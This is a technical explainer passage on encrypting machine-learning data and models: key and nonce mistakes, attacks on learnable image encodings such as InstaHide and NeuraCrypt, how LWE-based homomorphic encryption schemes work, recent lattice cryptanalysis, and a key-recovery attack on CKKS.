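The most common mistake is storing the key where a thief can find it. If a developer builds one key into an app, anyone who extracts it can unlock every customer's copy. Some of the apps that Sun and colleagues examined checked a licence before decrypting the model, but left the licence file unprotected. In 60 cases, different companies were using the same licence, and 12 companies shared one of them. Even careful users can expose a key on a server, because OpenVINO's training command takes the key as typed text, which many systems save in their command history.

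Reusing a nonce is a subtler error, and it can expose the weights without exposing the key. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model and encrypts a checkpoint before and after training, with the same key and, by mistake, the same nonce. Both files then use the same bit stream:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 00100101 (37) | 00101001 (41) |
| Bit stream | 10110110 | 10110110 |
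| Ciphertext | 10010011 | 10011111 |

A thief who steals both ciphertexts can download the public model and see that its first weight is 37, or 00100101 in binary. Comparing this with its ciphertext, 10010011, shows which bits the stream flipped. Flipping the same bits in the private model's ciphertext, 10011111, gives 00101001, the company's private weight of 41. The thief can repeat this for the whole file. Nonces repeat when a developer writes a fixed nonce into the code, or when a counter restarts from zero after a crash. With AES-GCM, a repeated nonce can also let an attacker forge tags. CryptoTensors avoids the danger by generating a new key and nonce for every tensor.

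Readable copies also survive in places that nobody thought to encrypt. The DataLad Handbook's *Encrypted data storage and transport*, a guide to a tool for managing research data, gives three commands for adding a file to an encrypted store, which save the file, send it to the store, and drop the unencrypted original. Anyone who forgets the last command leaves a readable file on the local machine. Training programs may keep decoded images on disk to speed up the next pass, and many write unencrypted checkpoints by default. A computer that runs short of memory may write decrypted weights to disk, and a crash report can contain them too. Encrypting the entire disk protects these copies if someone steals the machine, but not if an intruder logs in while it is running.

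Backups need protecting too, because a nightly backup may have copied the dataset before anyone encrypted it, and the company may keep that copy for years. The owner also needs a backup of the master key, because losing the key means losing the data, but storing it with the other backups repeats the secret_key.txt mistake. Rotating the master key does not change old backups, which still contain data keys wrapped under the old master key. The owner has to guard that old key for as long as those backups matter. Destroying every copy of it then makes those backups unreadable, including any the owner has forgotten.

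## Training on scrambled or conventionally encrypted data

Conventional encryption protects a dataset until the training program decrypts it. An owner who distrusts the training machine can instead upload encrypted images with their labels and train the network directly on the ciphertexts. Training fails if the owner uses AES properly, works slightly if the owner uses it badly, and works fairly well with schemes that scramble images lightly enough to leave some structure. An attacker can usually exploit the same structure.

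### Handwritten digits under AES

In *Conformal Prediction for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Balinsky, Krzemiński and Balinsky (2025) tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They trained the same small network on three versions of the images, without giving it a key.

| Images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 98.11% |
| AES, same key and initialisation vector throughout | 36.88% |
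| AES, new key for each image | 9.56% |

The network learned nothing when every image had its own key, because its accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. With a fixed key, it was right more than a third of the time.

The experiment used AES in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode, which scrambles 16 bytes at a time and combines each block with the previous block's ciphertext:

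c₁ = AES(p₁ ⊕ IV), and then cᵢ = AES(pᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁)

Here pᵢ is a block of the image, cᵢ is its ciphertext, and ⊕ flips the bits of one block wherever the other has a 1. The initialisation vector (IV) is a starting value that should be new for every message. If the key and IV stay the same, the ciphertexts of two images are identical up to the first block where the images differ, and have nothing recognisable in common from that block on.

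Balinsky and colleagues say only that identical inputs produce identical ciphertexts. Almost no two handwritten digits are identical, so the network probably relied on their blank margins. An MNIST image has 784 one-byte pixels, which make 49 blocks, and the top rows are usually empty. If two images are blank for the first four rows, their first seven ciphertext blocks match. The network could learn the ciphertext each block has when the image is blank up to that point, and so roughly where the ink begins. Some digits tend to start higher than others, so this would be a weak clue to which digit the image shows.

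Balinsky and colleagues treat the 36.88% accuracy as a sign that learning from encrypted data is feasible. They mainly want to replace a single guess with a set of candidate digits that reflects the network's uncertainty. With one method, the sets contained the right digit in 4,888 of 5,000 cases, but most listed seven or eight of the ten digits. A security engineer would see the same result as evidence of a leak in the encryption and would use a new IV for each image.

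### Why learnable ciphertexts leak

Cryptographers usually require encryption to have a property called indistinguishability under chosen plaintext, which they define with a game. An attacker without the key may ask for encryptions of any messages. The attacker then submits two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one picked by a coin toss, and guesses which it was. The encryption has this property if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time.

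An encryption scheme that lets a network learn from ciphertexts fails this test:

1. Suppose that a learner without the key can train on labelled ciphertexts and then predict the labels of new ones better than chance.
2. An attacker in the game can get labelled ciphertexts by requesting encryptions of images whose labels are obvious.
3. The attacker trains the learner on these, then submits two new images, such as a 3 and a 7.
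4. The attacker runs the trained classifier on the ciphertext that comes back, answers "3" or "7" if the classifier does, and otherwise tosses a coin.
5. Since the classifier beats chance, this wins more than half the time for at least one pair of digits.

The MNIST result gives an idea of the advantage. The classifier names the right digit 36.88% of the time, and each of the nine wrong digits about 7% of the time on average. If the digits are equally common, an attacker who picks a pair at random wins with probability 1/2 + (0.369 − 0.070)/2, or about 65%. (With a fixed IV the attacker can actually win every time, by requesting an encryption of the 3 and comparing.)

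So if encryption passes the test, no practical learner can get anything from the ciphertexts. Homomorphic encryption avoids the dilemma because the trained network is encrypted too, so the server can't read its predictions.

One objection is that this argument proves only that the label leaks, and the owner discloses the label anyway. Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021) take this view in *NeuraCrypt*, where they publish the diagnoses and try to hide everything else about the X-rays.

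*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) answers much of this objection with a game in which the two images must have the same label. It proves that an attacker can still tell the images apart if the encoding supports learning a wide enough range of tasks. Suppose two X-rays are both labelled "no fracture", but one shows an enlarged heart. If the encoding also allows someone to train a detector for enlarged hearts, an attacker can use that detector to tell the X-rays apart. The result is weaker for an encoding designed around a single task. Either an attacker can tell the images apart, or the scheme can be turned into an almost perfect classifier, which nobody knows how to build for most medical tasks.

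These theorems do not show that an attacker can reconstruct an image. They also assume that the attacker can run the encoder, so they apply to a scheme with a secret key only if the attacker can get images of their choice encoded. Finding out how much a particular scheme reveals requires attacking it.

### Scrambling pixels in blocks

Learnable image encryption makes pictures unrecognisable to people but still lets a network classify them. A simple version cuts each image into four-by-four-pixel squares and rearranges the pixels inside every square in the same secret order. It may also invert some pixels, turning dark into light. Each pixel stays close to its old neighbours and every square is scrambled the same way, so a network can learn from the scrambled images.

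An attacker who can get one chosen image encrypted does not have to try all of the about 21 trillion ways to order sixteen pixels. The attacker submits a picture in which the sixteen pixels of a square have different dark shades. The output shows where each shade went, and any that came out light were inverted. This reveals the key for the whole dataset. Without a chosen image, the attacker can look for an order that makes neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in most photographs. Yala and colleagues accept that such schemes, including one by Tanaka from 2018, preserve accuracy, but say they offer no privacy against realistic attacks.

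### InstaHide

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed blending images together. Their software mixes a private image with another private image and several random public ones, then flips the sign of each pixel at random:

encoded image = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₖxₖ)

The first two images are private and the rest are public. The weights λ add up to 1, and σ is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel. Pixel values are centred on zero, so some are negative. For example, if k = 4, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the four images have the values 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 at some pixel, the blend is 0.20 − 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.22. The encoded pixel is then 0.22 or −0.22, depending on its sign in σ. The software blends the private labels with the same weights, for example 0.4 "cat" and 0.3 "dog". It encodes every private image afresh for each pass through the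 data.

Training on the encoded images took less than 5% longer. Blending six images, four of them public, reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.9% to 72.1% on CIFAR-100. A differentially private method reached only 72.0% on CIFAR-10. A milder version, which blended four private images, scored 72.6% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training. However, that model still needed encoded inputs after training, and its accuracy on unencoded photographs was 1.4%.

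Huang and colleagues claimed only that their method would make the training images difficult to recover, not that it was as strong as established encryption. They estimated that a simple attack on four-image blends would have to search about 10¹⁴ combinations of public images. They also conjectured that attackers would find it hard to tell which encodings contained the same private image.

Carlini and colleagues disproved that conjecture. They first took absolute values, so that 0.22 and −0.22 both became 0.22, which made the sign flips irrelevant. They then trained a network on other images to detect whether two encodings shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time, which let them group the encodings by private image. They recovered most of the weights from the blended labels, then used an optimisation program to search for the private images that best explained all the encodings.

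InstaHide's designers published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images as a challenge, so each private image was blended into about 100 of them. Carlini and colleagues recovered near-copies of all 100 private images in under an hour.

Huang and colleagues replied that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images. At that rate, attacking a dataset 100 times larger would take a million times longer. They added that the attack could not work on a single encoding and that the owner would not normally publish encodings. In federated learning, participants train on their own machines and share only updates computed from their data, so an attacker would first have to recover the encodings from those updates.

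A second attack by Carlini and colleagues counters the first two points. It works on a single encoding, in time proportional to the number of public images, although it needs those exact images and sometimes fails. The point about federated learning is fair, but it doesn't apply to a hospital that wants to upload its dataset to a rented server. Huang and colleagues had also suggested InstaHide for that use, so that participants with little computing power could send encoded images to a central machine.

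### NeuraCrypt

NeuraCrypt's secret key is a neural network with random weights. A hospital cuts each X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patches and runs every patch through this network. Partway through, the software adds a random vector that depends on the patch's position, and at the end it shuffles the patches, in a different order for each X-ray. Each patch becomes 2,048 numbers, so the encoded X-ray has eight times as many numbers as the original. The hospital publishes the encodings with their diagnoses, and anyone can train on them. Only the hospital can use the resulting model on new patients, because nobody else can encode their X-rays.

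Yala and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability, in percent, that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 50. With training data from one hospital, the average was 80 both with and without encoding. With data from another, it was 79 with encoding and 77 without. When two hospitals pooled their data under separate keys, the average was 82, the same as with raw images. Encoding therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, at least compared with the rather simple one-layer model trained on raw images.

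NeuraCrypt's designers wanted to prevent outsiders from learning anything about an X-ray beyond its diagnosis. They proved that an ideal scheme would do this, but nobody can build that scheme in practice, and they said the proof did not cover NeuraCrypt. Their own attacks on NeuraCrypt failed, so they invited others to try.

In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) solved one of the NeuraCrypt challenges within months. The task was to match a set of original X-rays to their encodings, which were supplied in random order.

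1. The attackers made random encoders of their own and trained a network to judge whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. It used simple statistics, such as the average brightness and the spread, and was right up to 80% of the time when guessing would give 50%.
2. They combined these judgements across all the patches of an image and chose the best overall matching. Only about 2% of the matches were correct.
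3. The position vectors made patches from the same part of different X-rays resemble each other. This let the attackers undo the shuffling and match the images again, which raised the share of correct matches to about half, and then to nearly all.
4. They trained a copy of the hospital's secret network on the matched pairs. About 60 correct pairs contain enough information to determine it.

The attack correctly matched all 14,643 X-rays in under six hours on one machine. The copied encoder would also help an attacker with any images the hospital encoded later under the same key.

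NeuraCrypt's designers replied that an attacker who already had every original would have no reason to attack. Their main challenge, in which the attacker has the encodings and other public X-rays but not the originals, remained unsolved. Carlini and colleagues objected that a patient can obtain their own scan, and that cryptographers long ago stopped accepting security against attackers who see only ciphertexts as sufficient. They also built a plainly insecure scheme that would pass the main challenge.

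Carlini and colleagues concede that their attack needs some of the original data, and that NeuraCrypt was still safe in 2021 against an attacker who had only the encodings. But a hospital can't recall a published dataset, so the scheme would have to withstand every attack invented during the patients' lifetimes.

Yala, Quach and colleagues (2022) tried to repair the weakness with *Syfer*. It alternates random layers, which form the key, with layers trained to defeat a matching attack. It also permutes the labels, so that the published data does not show which label means "pneumonia". In a test with 10,000 originals and 10,000 encodings, their attacker needed an average of 8,411 guesses to find one correct match, close to the 10,000 or so for blind guessing. The attacker needed one guess against InstaHide in the same test.

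This protection reduces accuracy. The average AUC was 78, compared with 84 for the same architecture on raw X-rays and 86 for the best model. The count of 8,411 guesses depends on the attacker that Yala and colleagues trained, and a better one might need far fewer. NeuraCrypt had also survived its designers' own attacks. Syfer's threat model excludes attackers who can get chosen images encoded, such as anyone who can add a few scans to the hospital's dataset.

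### Amalgam

*Amalgam* (Taki and Mastorakis, 2024) hides the data and the model's architecture from a cloud provider by surrounding both with fake material. The owner's computer inserts random pixels into images, or random tokens into text, and adds fake sub-networks to the model. The real sub-network skips the fake pixels, while the others read random selections of pixels. The real layers can send values to the fake ones but never receive any from them, so the real layers learn as they would alone. After training, the owner extracts the real sub-network, which works on ordinary images and runs at its normal speed.

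Accuracy hardly changed in the tests, but training took longer (see the table). The percentages are how much the owner chooses to add to the model and data. At 100%, the number of parameters doubles and each side of an image doubles in length, so an image dataset becomes four times as large.

| Model and dataset | Training time, original | With 25% added | With 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,359 s | 2,756 s | 3,474 s |
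| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1,708 s | 4,814 s | 12,081 s |
| Transformer, WikiText2 | 376 s | 405 s | 520 s |

Taki and Mastorakis call the overhead modest. That is fair for the text model, but VGG16 took seven times as long. Amalgam is much faster than the cryptographic alternatives they tried. On a small digit-recognition network, one pass through the data took 25 seconds without protection and 99 seconds with Amalgam. A method that splits the computation among several parties took almost five minutes, and one using homomorphic encryption took more than three days.

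The case for Amalgam's security rests partly on the number of possibilities an attacker would have to search. At the 100% setting, there are about 10⁷⁶⁴ ways to choose which pixels of an MNIST image are real. Taki and Mastorakis also tried and failed to remove the fake pixels with noise-reduction software, to reconstruct images from the training updates, and to identify the real sub-network with a tool that explains a model's decisions.

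However, the provider can narrow the search, because the uploaded model has to specify which pixels each sub-network reads in order to run. One of the test models had three sub-networks, so a curious provider could display the three selections of pixels and see which one looked like a digit. Padding the images with pixels from real photographs, which Amalgam allows, would not help much, because a random selection of them would still look jumbled. Adding hundreds of sub-networks would make the inspection tedious for a person, but a program could do it quickly. The reported attacks do not include this inspection.

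## How homomorphic encryption computes on hidden numbers

Unlike lightly scrambled images, homomorphic ciphertexts look random to the server, and so do the results it computes from them. The three schemes compared below all hide a number under a random mask and a little noise.

### One number under a mask

Learning-with-errors (LWE) encryption hides a small whole number m like this:

b = a·s + Δm + e mod q

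The secret key s is a list of numbers. For each message, the software picks a new random list a, the mask, and computes a·s by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The scale Δ keeps the possible messages apart, and e is a small random error, the noise. "Mod q" means that results wrap round at q, as hours do at 12. The ciphertext consists of a and b, which anyone may see.

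Suppose q = 1024 and Δ = 128, which leaves room for eight messages, 0 to 7. Let s = (1, 0, 1), a = (100, 200, 300), m = 3 and e = 5. Then a·s = 100 + 0 + 300 = 400, and

b = 400 + 128 × 3 + 5 = 789

To decrypt, the key holder subtracts a·s from b, which gives 789 − 400 = 389. Dividing by 128 gives 3.04, which rounds to 3.

The noise looks like a nuisance, but the security depends on it. If e were always 0, an attacker who knew a few of the messages could write down exact equations such as 100s₁ + 200s₂ + 300s₃ = 400, and a handful of them would give away the key by school algebra. With noise, every equation is slightly wrong, and combining equations to eliminate the unknowns makes the errors pile up until the answer is useless. (The toy key has only eight possible values, so an attacker could simply try them all. Real keys have hundreds or thousands of entries.)

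The mask has to be new each time, for much the same reason as a nonce in AES. If the owner reused the mask above for m = 2 with noise −7, b would be 649. An attacker could subtract this from 789 to get 140, divide by 128 to get about 1.09, and round to learn that the two messages differ by 1. Smart and Walter (2026) stress in *Randomization in FHE and TFHE* that an LWE scheme is secure only if both the mask and the noise are suitably random.

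### Arithmetic on ciphertexts

To add two hidden numbers, the server adds their ciphertexts entry by entry. To multiply a hidden number by an unencrypted weight, it multiplies every entry of the ciphertext by that weight. It doesn't need the key for either operation. The table shows what the key holder gets after decrypting the results.

| Ciphertext | a | b | b − a·s mod 1024 | Divided by 128 | Message | Noise |
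|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (100, 200, 300) | 789 | 389 | 3.04 | 3 | 5 |
| Second | (50, 10, 500) | 799 | 249 | 1.95 | 2 | −7 |
| First + second | (150, 210, 800) | 564 | 638 | 4.98 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 × first | (200, 400, 600) | 554 | 778 | 6.08 | 6 | 10 |

In the third row, 789 + 799 = 1588, which wraps round to 564. The key holder computes 564 − 950 = −386, which wraps round to 638, and recovers 5. With these two operations a server can already compute a neuron's weighted sum, provided that the total stays within the range of messages. (They also let a malicious server change a hidden number without reading it.)

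The arithmetic also applies to the noise. The two errors happened to cancel in the sum, but doubling the message doubled the noise. Decryption works only while the noise is smaller than half of Δ, which is 64 here. Multiplying the first ciphertext by 12 gives noise of 60, which still decrypts correctly. Multiplying it by 13 gives noise of 65, which makes the decrypted message one too high.

A real neuron would produce too much noise for the toy scheme. Suppose it has 784 inputs, each ciphertext has noise of about 3, and the weights are about 4 in size. The errors partly cancel, so the total noise is about 3 × 4 × √784 = 336, five times the limit. Practical schemes therefore use a much larger q, often 2⁶⁴ or more, and a larger Δ.

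### Multiplying two hidden numbers

Sometimes both factors are encrypted, for example when the server squares a hidden value or when the weights are secret too. With the masks removed, the two toy ciphertexts are 389 and 249. Their product is 96,861, and dividing by 128 brings it back to the usual scale:

96,861 / 128 = 756.7 = 128 × 6 − 11.3

The message is 3 × 2 = 6, and the noise is now −11.3. Most of the noise comes from each message multiplying the other ciphertext's noise, since 3 × (−7) + 2 × 5 = −11. In a real scheme the noise grows faster, because wrapping round at q adds to it.

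The server cannot remove the masks, so it multiplies the expressions b − a·s without knowing s. The result contains products of key entries, such as s₁s₃, so it no longer has the form of an ordinary ciphertext. The server restores that form with an evaluation key, in which the owner has encrypted these products. This step, called key switching, makes multiplying two ciphertexts much slower than multiplying one by an unencrypted weight.

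CKKS, the approximate scheme, allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. After each one, the software divides the ciphertext by the scale to restore its size, and the modulus q shrinks by the same factor. A 600-bit modulus with a 40-bit scale allows about 13. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, call the number of multiplications left the ciphertext's level. Multiplications use up separate levels only when one depends on the result of another, so computing x⁸ takes three levels, for x², x⁴ and x⁸, while a thousand independent squarings take one.

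### Many numbers in one ciphertext

In the toy scheme, a mask of three numbers hides one number. Using a mask of a thousand numbers to hide only one would be wasteful, so most schemes use polynomials instead of lists. They replace Xⁿ with −1 wherever it appears, so every polynomial has n coefficients, where n is called the ring degree.

For example, when n = 2, multiplying a mask of 100 + 200X by a key of 1 + X gives 100 + 300X + 200X². Since X² counts as −1, this becomes −100 + 300X. The mask now hides as many numbers as it contains, which is two here and 32,768 when n = 32,768. This version of the problem is called Ring-LWE. The new US encryption standards use Module-LWE, which combines several smaller polynomials. The number of polynomials is called the rank.

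The schemes then encode data so that one multiplication of polynomials multiplies many separate values at once. A CKKS ciphertext holds up to n/2 values in slots, and the server can add, multiply or rotate them. Rotation lets it add up values that sit in different slots. Take the hidden inputs (1, 2, 3, 4) and the weights (2, 0, 1, 3):

1. Multiplying slot by slot gives (2, 0, 3, 12).
2. Rotating by two places gives (3, 12, 2, 0), and adding this to the previous result gives (5, 12, 5, 12).
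3. Rotating by one place gives (12, 5, 12, 5), and adding again gives (17, 17, 17, 17).

Every slot now contains the weighted sum, 17. Adding up 1,024 slots in this way takes ten rotations, each with its own key switching. According to Lim and colleagues, rotations and multiplications of two ciphertexts take more computation than any other operation except bootstrapping, so programmers work hard to arrange the data in ways that need few of them.

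Packing many values into one CKKS ciphertext keeps the storage manageable. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials. With n = 32,768 and a 600-bit modulus, it takes up 2 × 32,768 × 75 bytes, or 4.9 MB, even if it encrypts only a single number. When full, it holds 16,384 values at 300 bytes each. An X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels fits into four ciphertexts, which take up about 20 MB, compared with 66 KB unencrypted.

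The keys are larger still. Each rotation distance needs its own evaluation key. In a common arrangement, each key is about 20 MB at these settings, so a network that uses 50 different distances needs about 1 GB of keys. The hospital uploads them once and the server reuses them for every image.

TFHE usually encrypts one small integer per ciphertext. A typical ciphertext is a mask of 2,048 numbers plus b, at 8 bytes each, so it needs 16 KB for 4 bits of data. The same X-ray at 4 bits per pixel would take about 1 GB. The hospital can reduce the upload to 8 bytes per pixel, or half a megabyte, by sending only the b values and a short random seed from which the server generates all the masks. The ciphertexts that the server computes from these can't be shortened this way.

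### Bootstrapping

Eventually the noise gets too large or the levels run out. The owner could decrypt the values and encrypt them again, but would then have to stay online throughout the computation. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way for the server to refresh the ciphertexts without the owner's help. The owner gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This process, called bootstrapping, produces a new ciphertext of the same message, containing only the noise that bootstrapping itself adds.

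TFHE does this with a table of answers. For example, the server needs to apply some function f to the 3 hidden in the toy ciphertext.

1. The server arranges 1,024 entries in a wheel, with 128 copies of the answer for each message. Entries 320 to 447 all contain f(3).
2. It turns the wheel by b = 789 places.
3. It turns the wheel back by 100 places if s₁ = 1, by 200 if s₂ = 1, and by 300 if s₃ = 1. Using the encrypted key entries, it can do this without finding out whether the wheel moved.
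4. The wheel has now turned by 789 − 100 − 300 = 389 places, and the entry at the top is an encryption of f(3).

The noise of 5 made no difference, because the neighbouring entries are copies. Bootstrapping a TFHE ciphertext therefore resets its noise and evaluates a function on it. Zama reports in *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond* that its first version took 53 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and that a graphics processor now needs less than one, for 4-bit messages at the same level of security.

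TFHE works on small integers because each extra bit doubles the number of different answers, so the wheel must be twice as long to keep the same number of copies of each. Real wheels have a few thousand places.

Bootstrapping in CKKS restores levels but does not remove the noise, which stays in the message as a small error. It handles thousands of slots at once, but it has to approximate reduction modulo q with a polynomial, which uses up ten or more levels. Lim and colleagues say bootstrapping is often the main bottleneck when a language model runs under encryption.

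### CKKS, BFV and TFHE

BFV is an older scheme that computes exactly on packed integers. It works well for the weighted sums in a quantised network, but functions such as ReLU are difficult to compute with it.

| | CKKS | BFV | TFHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Real, approximate | Integers, exact | Small integers, exact |
| Values per ciphertext | Up to n/2 | Up to n | Usually one |
| Works best for | Large weighted sums | Large weighted sums of integers | Functions of single values |
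| ReLU | Approximate polynomial | Polynomial, exact only at a very high degree | Table lookup |
| Bootstrapping | Slow, but for thousands of values at once | Slow, and often avoided | Fast, but one value at a time |

An ordinary program applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, by checking the sign of each number. A server can't check the sign of an encrypted number, but in TFHE it can use a lookup table instead. The toy scheme can represent negative numbers by letting 4, 5, 6 and 7 stand for −4, −3, −2 and −1. The ReLU table for inputs 0 to 7 is then 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the result is exact.

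CKKS has no tables of this kind. Within each slot the server can only add and multiply, so it can compute only polynomials. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so no polynomial matches it exactly. Between −1 and 1, the quadratic with the smallest average squared error is 0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x².

| x | −5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Quadratic | 9.31 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 1.06 | 14.31 |

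Inside the range, the quadratic's error is tolerable, and training the network with the quadratic can compensate for it. Outside the range, the quadratic is far too inaccurate, so the designer has to make sure that no value strays far. A polynomial of higher degree is more accurate, but because ReLU has a corner, the largest error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the degree. Getting it down to 0.001 takes a degree of about 140, which uses eight levels for a single layer's ReLU. Designers can save some multiplications by feeding one low-degree polynomial into another.

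Since the schemes have opposite strengths, some systems combine them. *Understanding Virtual Machines over Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Bian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 125 works and sorts the designs into those that process encrypted values one at a time, those that process many at once, and hybrids. A hybrid might compute the weighted sums in CKKS and convert the results to TFHE for the ReLU, although the conversion also takes time.

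### What the security rests on

All three schemes assume that nobody can efficiently solve LWE, the problem of recovering s from many pairs of a and b, or even of telling such pairs from random numbers. The masks define a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, here in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The values of b together form a point that lies close to a lattice point because the noise is small. Finding that lattice point would reveal the key. This is easy on a sheet of graph paper, but no known method does it efficiently in so many dimensions.

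Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues proved in *Classical hardness of learning with errors* that LWE is at least as hard as standard lattice problems in the worst case. An efficient method for breaking random LWE keys would therefore also solve the hardest instances of those lattice problems. The proof doesn't show how large n should be, so designers choose it by estimating how many operations the best known attacks would take, usually aiming for at least 2¹²⁸.

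Security depends on the size of the modulus q as well as on n. Laine and Lauter showed in *Key Recovery for LWE in Polynomial Time* that LWE becomes easy to solve when q is exponentially large compared with n and the noise is narrow. A deep computation needs a large q, so it also needs a large n to stay secure, which makes the ciphertexts larger.

Homomorphic encryption rests on two further assumptions. Most schemes rely on Ring-LWE, whose extra algebraic structure might help an attacker. With bootstrapping, the owner also has to hand over an encrypted copy of the secret key and assume this is safe. Nobody has found an attack that exploits the encrypted key, or proved that sharing it is safe assuming only that LWE is hard.

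### The quantum attack of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by its AI, that exploits the algebraic structure. For lattices of a fixed rank, its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing like n^(log n) instead of exponentially in n. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though he saw no imminent danger. He later added, as Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the practical effect may depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part.

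Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against the US standards than older attacks, which are already far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the smallest versions. The reviewers expect improvements soon and recommend preparing to replace schemes quickly. Anthropic reported no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure.

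CIRG assessed the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards but gave no figure for homomorphic encryption, so any claim about CKKS or BFV is an inference. The attack's speed-up appears as the ring degree n grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by raising the rank. CKKS and BFV use a single polynomial instead of several, and their n is typically between 8,192 and 131,072. Both differences make them look like more natural targets for the attack.

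That does not mean they are close to being broken. If the exponent grows with the square of log n, it is four times larger at n = 65,536 than at n = 256. Other things being equal, the attack would then be much harder against CKKS than against ML-KEM. But the lower rank of CKKS makes the attack easier, by an amount that can't be worked out from the formula. Ryan (2026) also points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the size of the modulus and of the noise has an outsized effect on whether an attack succeeds, and a CKKS modulus has hundreds of bits while ML-KEM's has 12. A proper estimate for common CKKS settings would be more useful than this reasoning.

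An earlier scare shows why the modulus matters. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for certain versions of LWE. *The Paper*, a thread on the forum of the software library OpenFHE, noted that CKKS and BFV were closer to the versions under attack, in the relation between n and q, than TFHE or the schemes behind the US standards were. Chen withdrew the main claim eight days after the announcement because of an error in step 9 of the algorithm (Schneier, 2024, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*).

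Switching to TFHE may not avoid the 2026 attack. Its ordinary ciphertexts can use plain LWE, but its bootstrapping key normally encrypts the secret key under a ring version of LWE, so an attacker who broke the ring version would get the secret key and could decrypt everything. Aaronson favours using lattices without the ring structure and accepting larger keys. This would be a serious drawback for homomorphic encryption, because the ring structure lets one mask hide thousands of numbers.

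Current attacks pose little threat to a hospital that needs an encrypted prediction this week, but a server can store the encrypted X-rays until a better attack exists.

### Attacks with ordinary computers

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, which gave a faster method for a famous logic problem, led to a separate line of attack. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) turns Ring-LWE into a network of yes-or-no constraints and applies a theorem from OpenAI's work. ChatGPT wrote the paper with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The result is conditional on that theorem, and the basic version also assumes a key of zeros and ones, as in the toy example, and noise spread evenly over a known range.

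With r standing for the number of low-order bits that the attack keeps and m for the number of ring samples, the running time is

2^O(mnr / √log(mnr))

The gain is the square root in the denominator. With one sample, n = 65,536 and r = 8, it is √19, or about 4.4, which the unknown constant hidden by the O notation could easily outweigh. The paper is presented as an exposition for mathematical review and disclaims any practical attack, because the new method starts to help only at astronomical sizes.

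Two months earlier, Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proved a similarly small gain for LWE without the ring structure. The algorithm's time and memory grow like 2 to the power of n / ln ln n, up to a constant in the exponent, and ln ln n is about 1.9 for n = 1,024. The proof does not directly cover the structured problem behind ML-KEM. These results weaken the belief that lattice attacks must take fully exponential time, but they are no reason to change n today.

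### When a decrypted answer gives away the key

An attacker can break CKKS without a quantum computer if its user shares decrypted results carelessly. When the owner of the toy key decrypts the first ciphertext exactly, rounding removes the noise and leaves 3. CKKS would instead keep the noise as part of an approximate answer and return 389/128 = 3.0390625.

Suppose the owner passes that number to the server, which still has the ciphertext. The server multiplies it by 128 to get 389 and subtracts this from 789:

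100s₁ + 200s₂ + 300s₃ = 789 − 389 = 400

This equation has no noise. If each key entry is 0 or 1, the only solution is the secret key, (1, 0, 1). With a real CKKS ciphertext, a single sufficiently precise result can give enough equations to solve for the entire key.

Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio described this attack in 2020 and applied it to four homomorphic encryption libraries, according to the encyclopedia article *Fully homomorphic encryption*. A server that follows the protocol can still carry out the attack if it sees a decrypted result, which a client might share for innocent reasons. For example, a hospital might send a strange prediction back to the provider for debugging, or train a model under encryption and then publish the decrypted weights.

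CKKS is secure in the ordinary chosen-plaintext game, because the attacker there never sees anything decrypted. A stricter version, IND-CPA-D, adds decrypted results.

The usual countermeasure is noise flooding. Before sharing a result, the key holder adds fresh random noise much larger than the original noise to hide it. This reduces precision somewhat, and the designer may have to choose a larger modulus to compensate. Rounding to a few decimal places instead is less dependable, because a value near a rounding boundary can still reveal something about the noise. Owners who keep all decrypted results to themselves don't need flooding.

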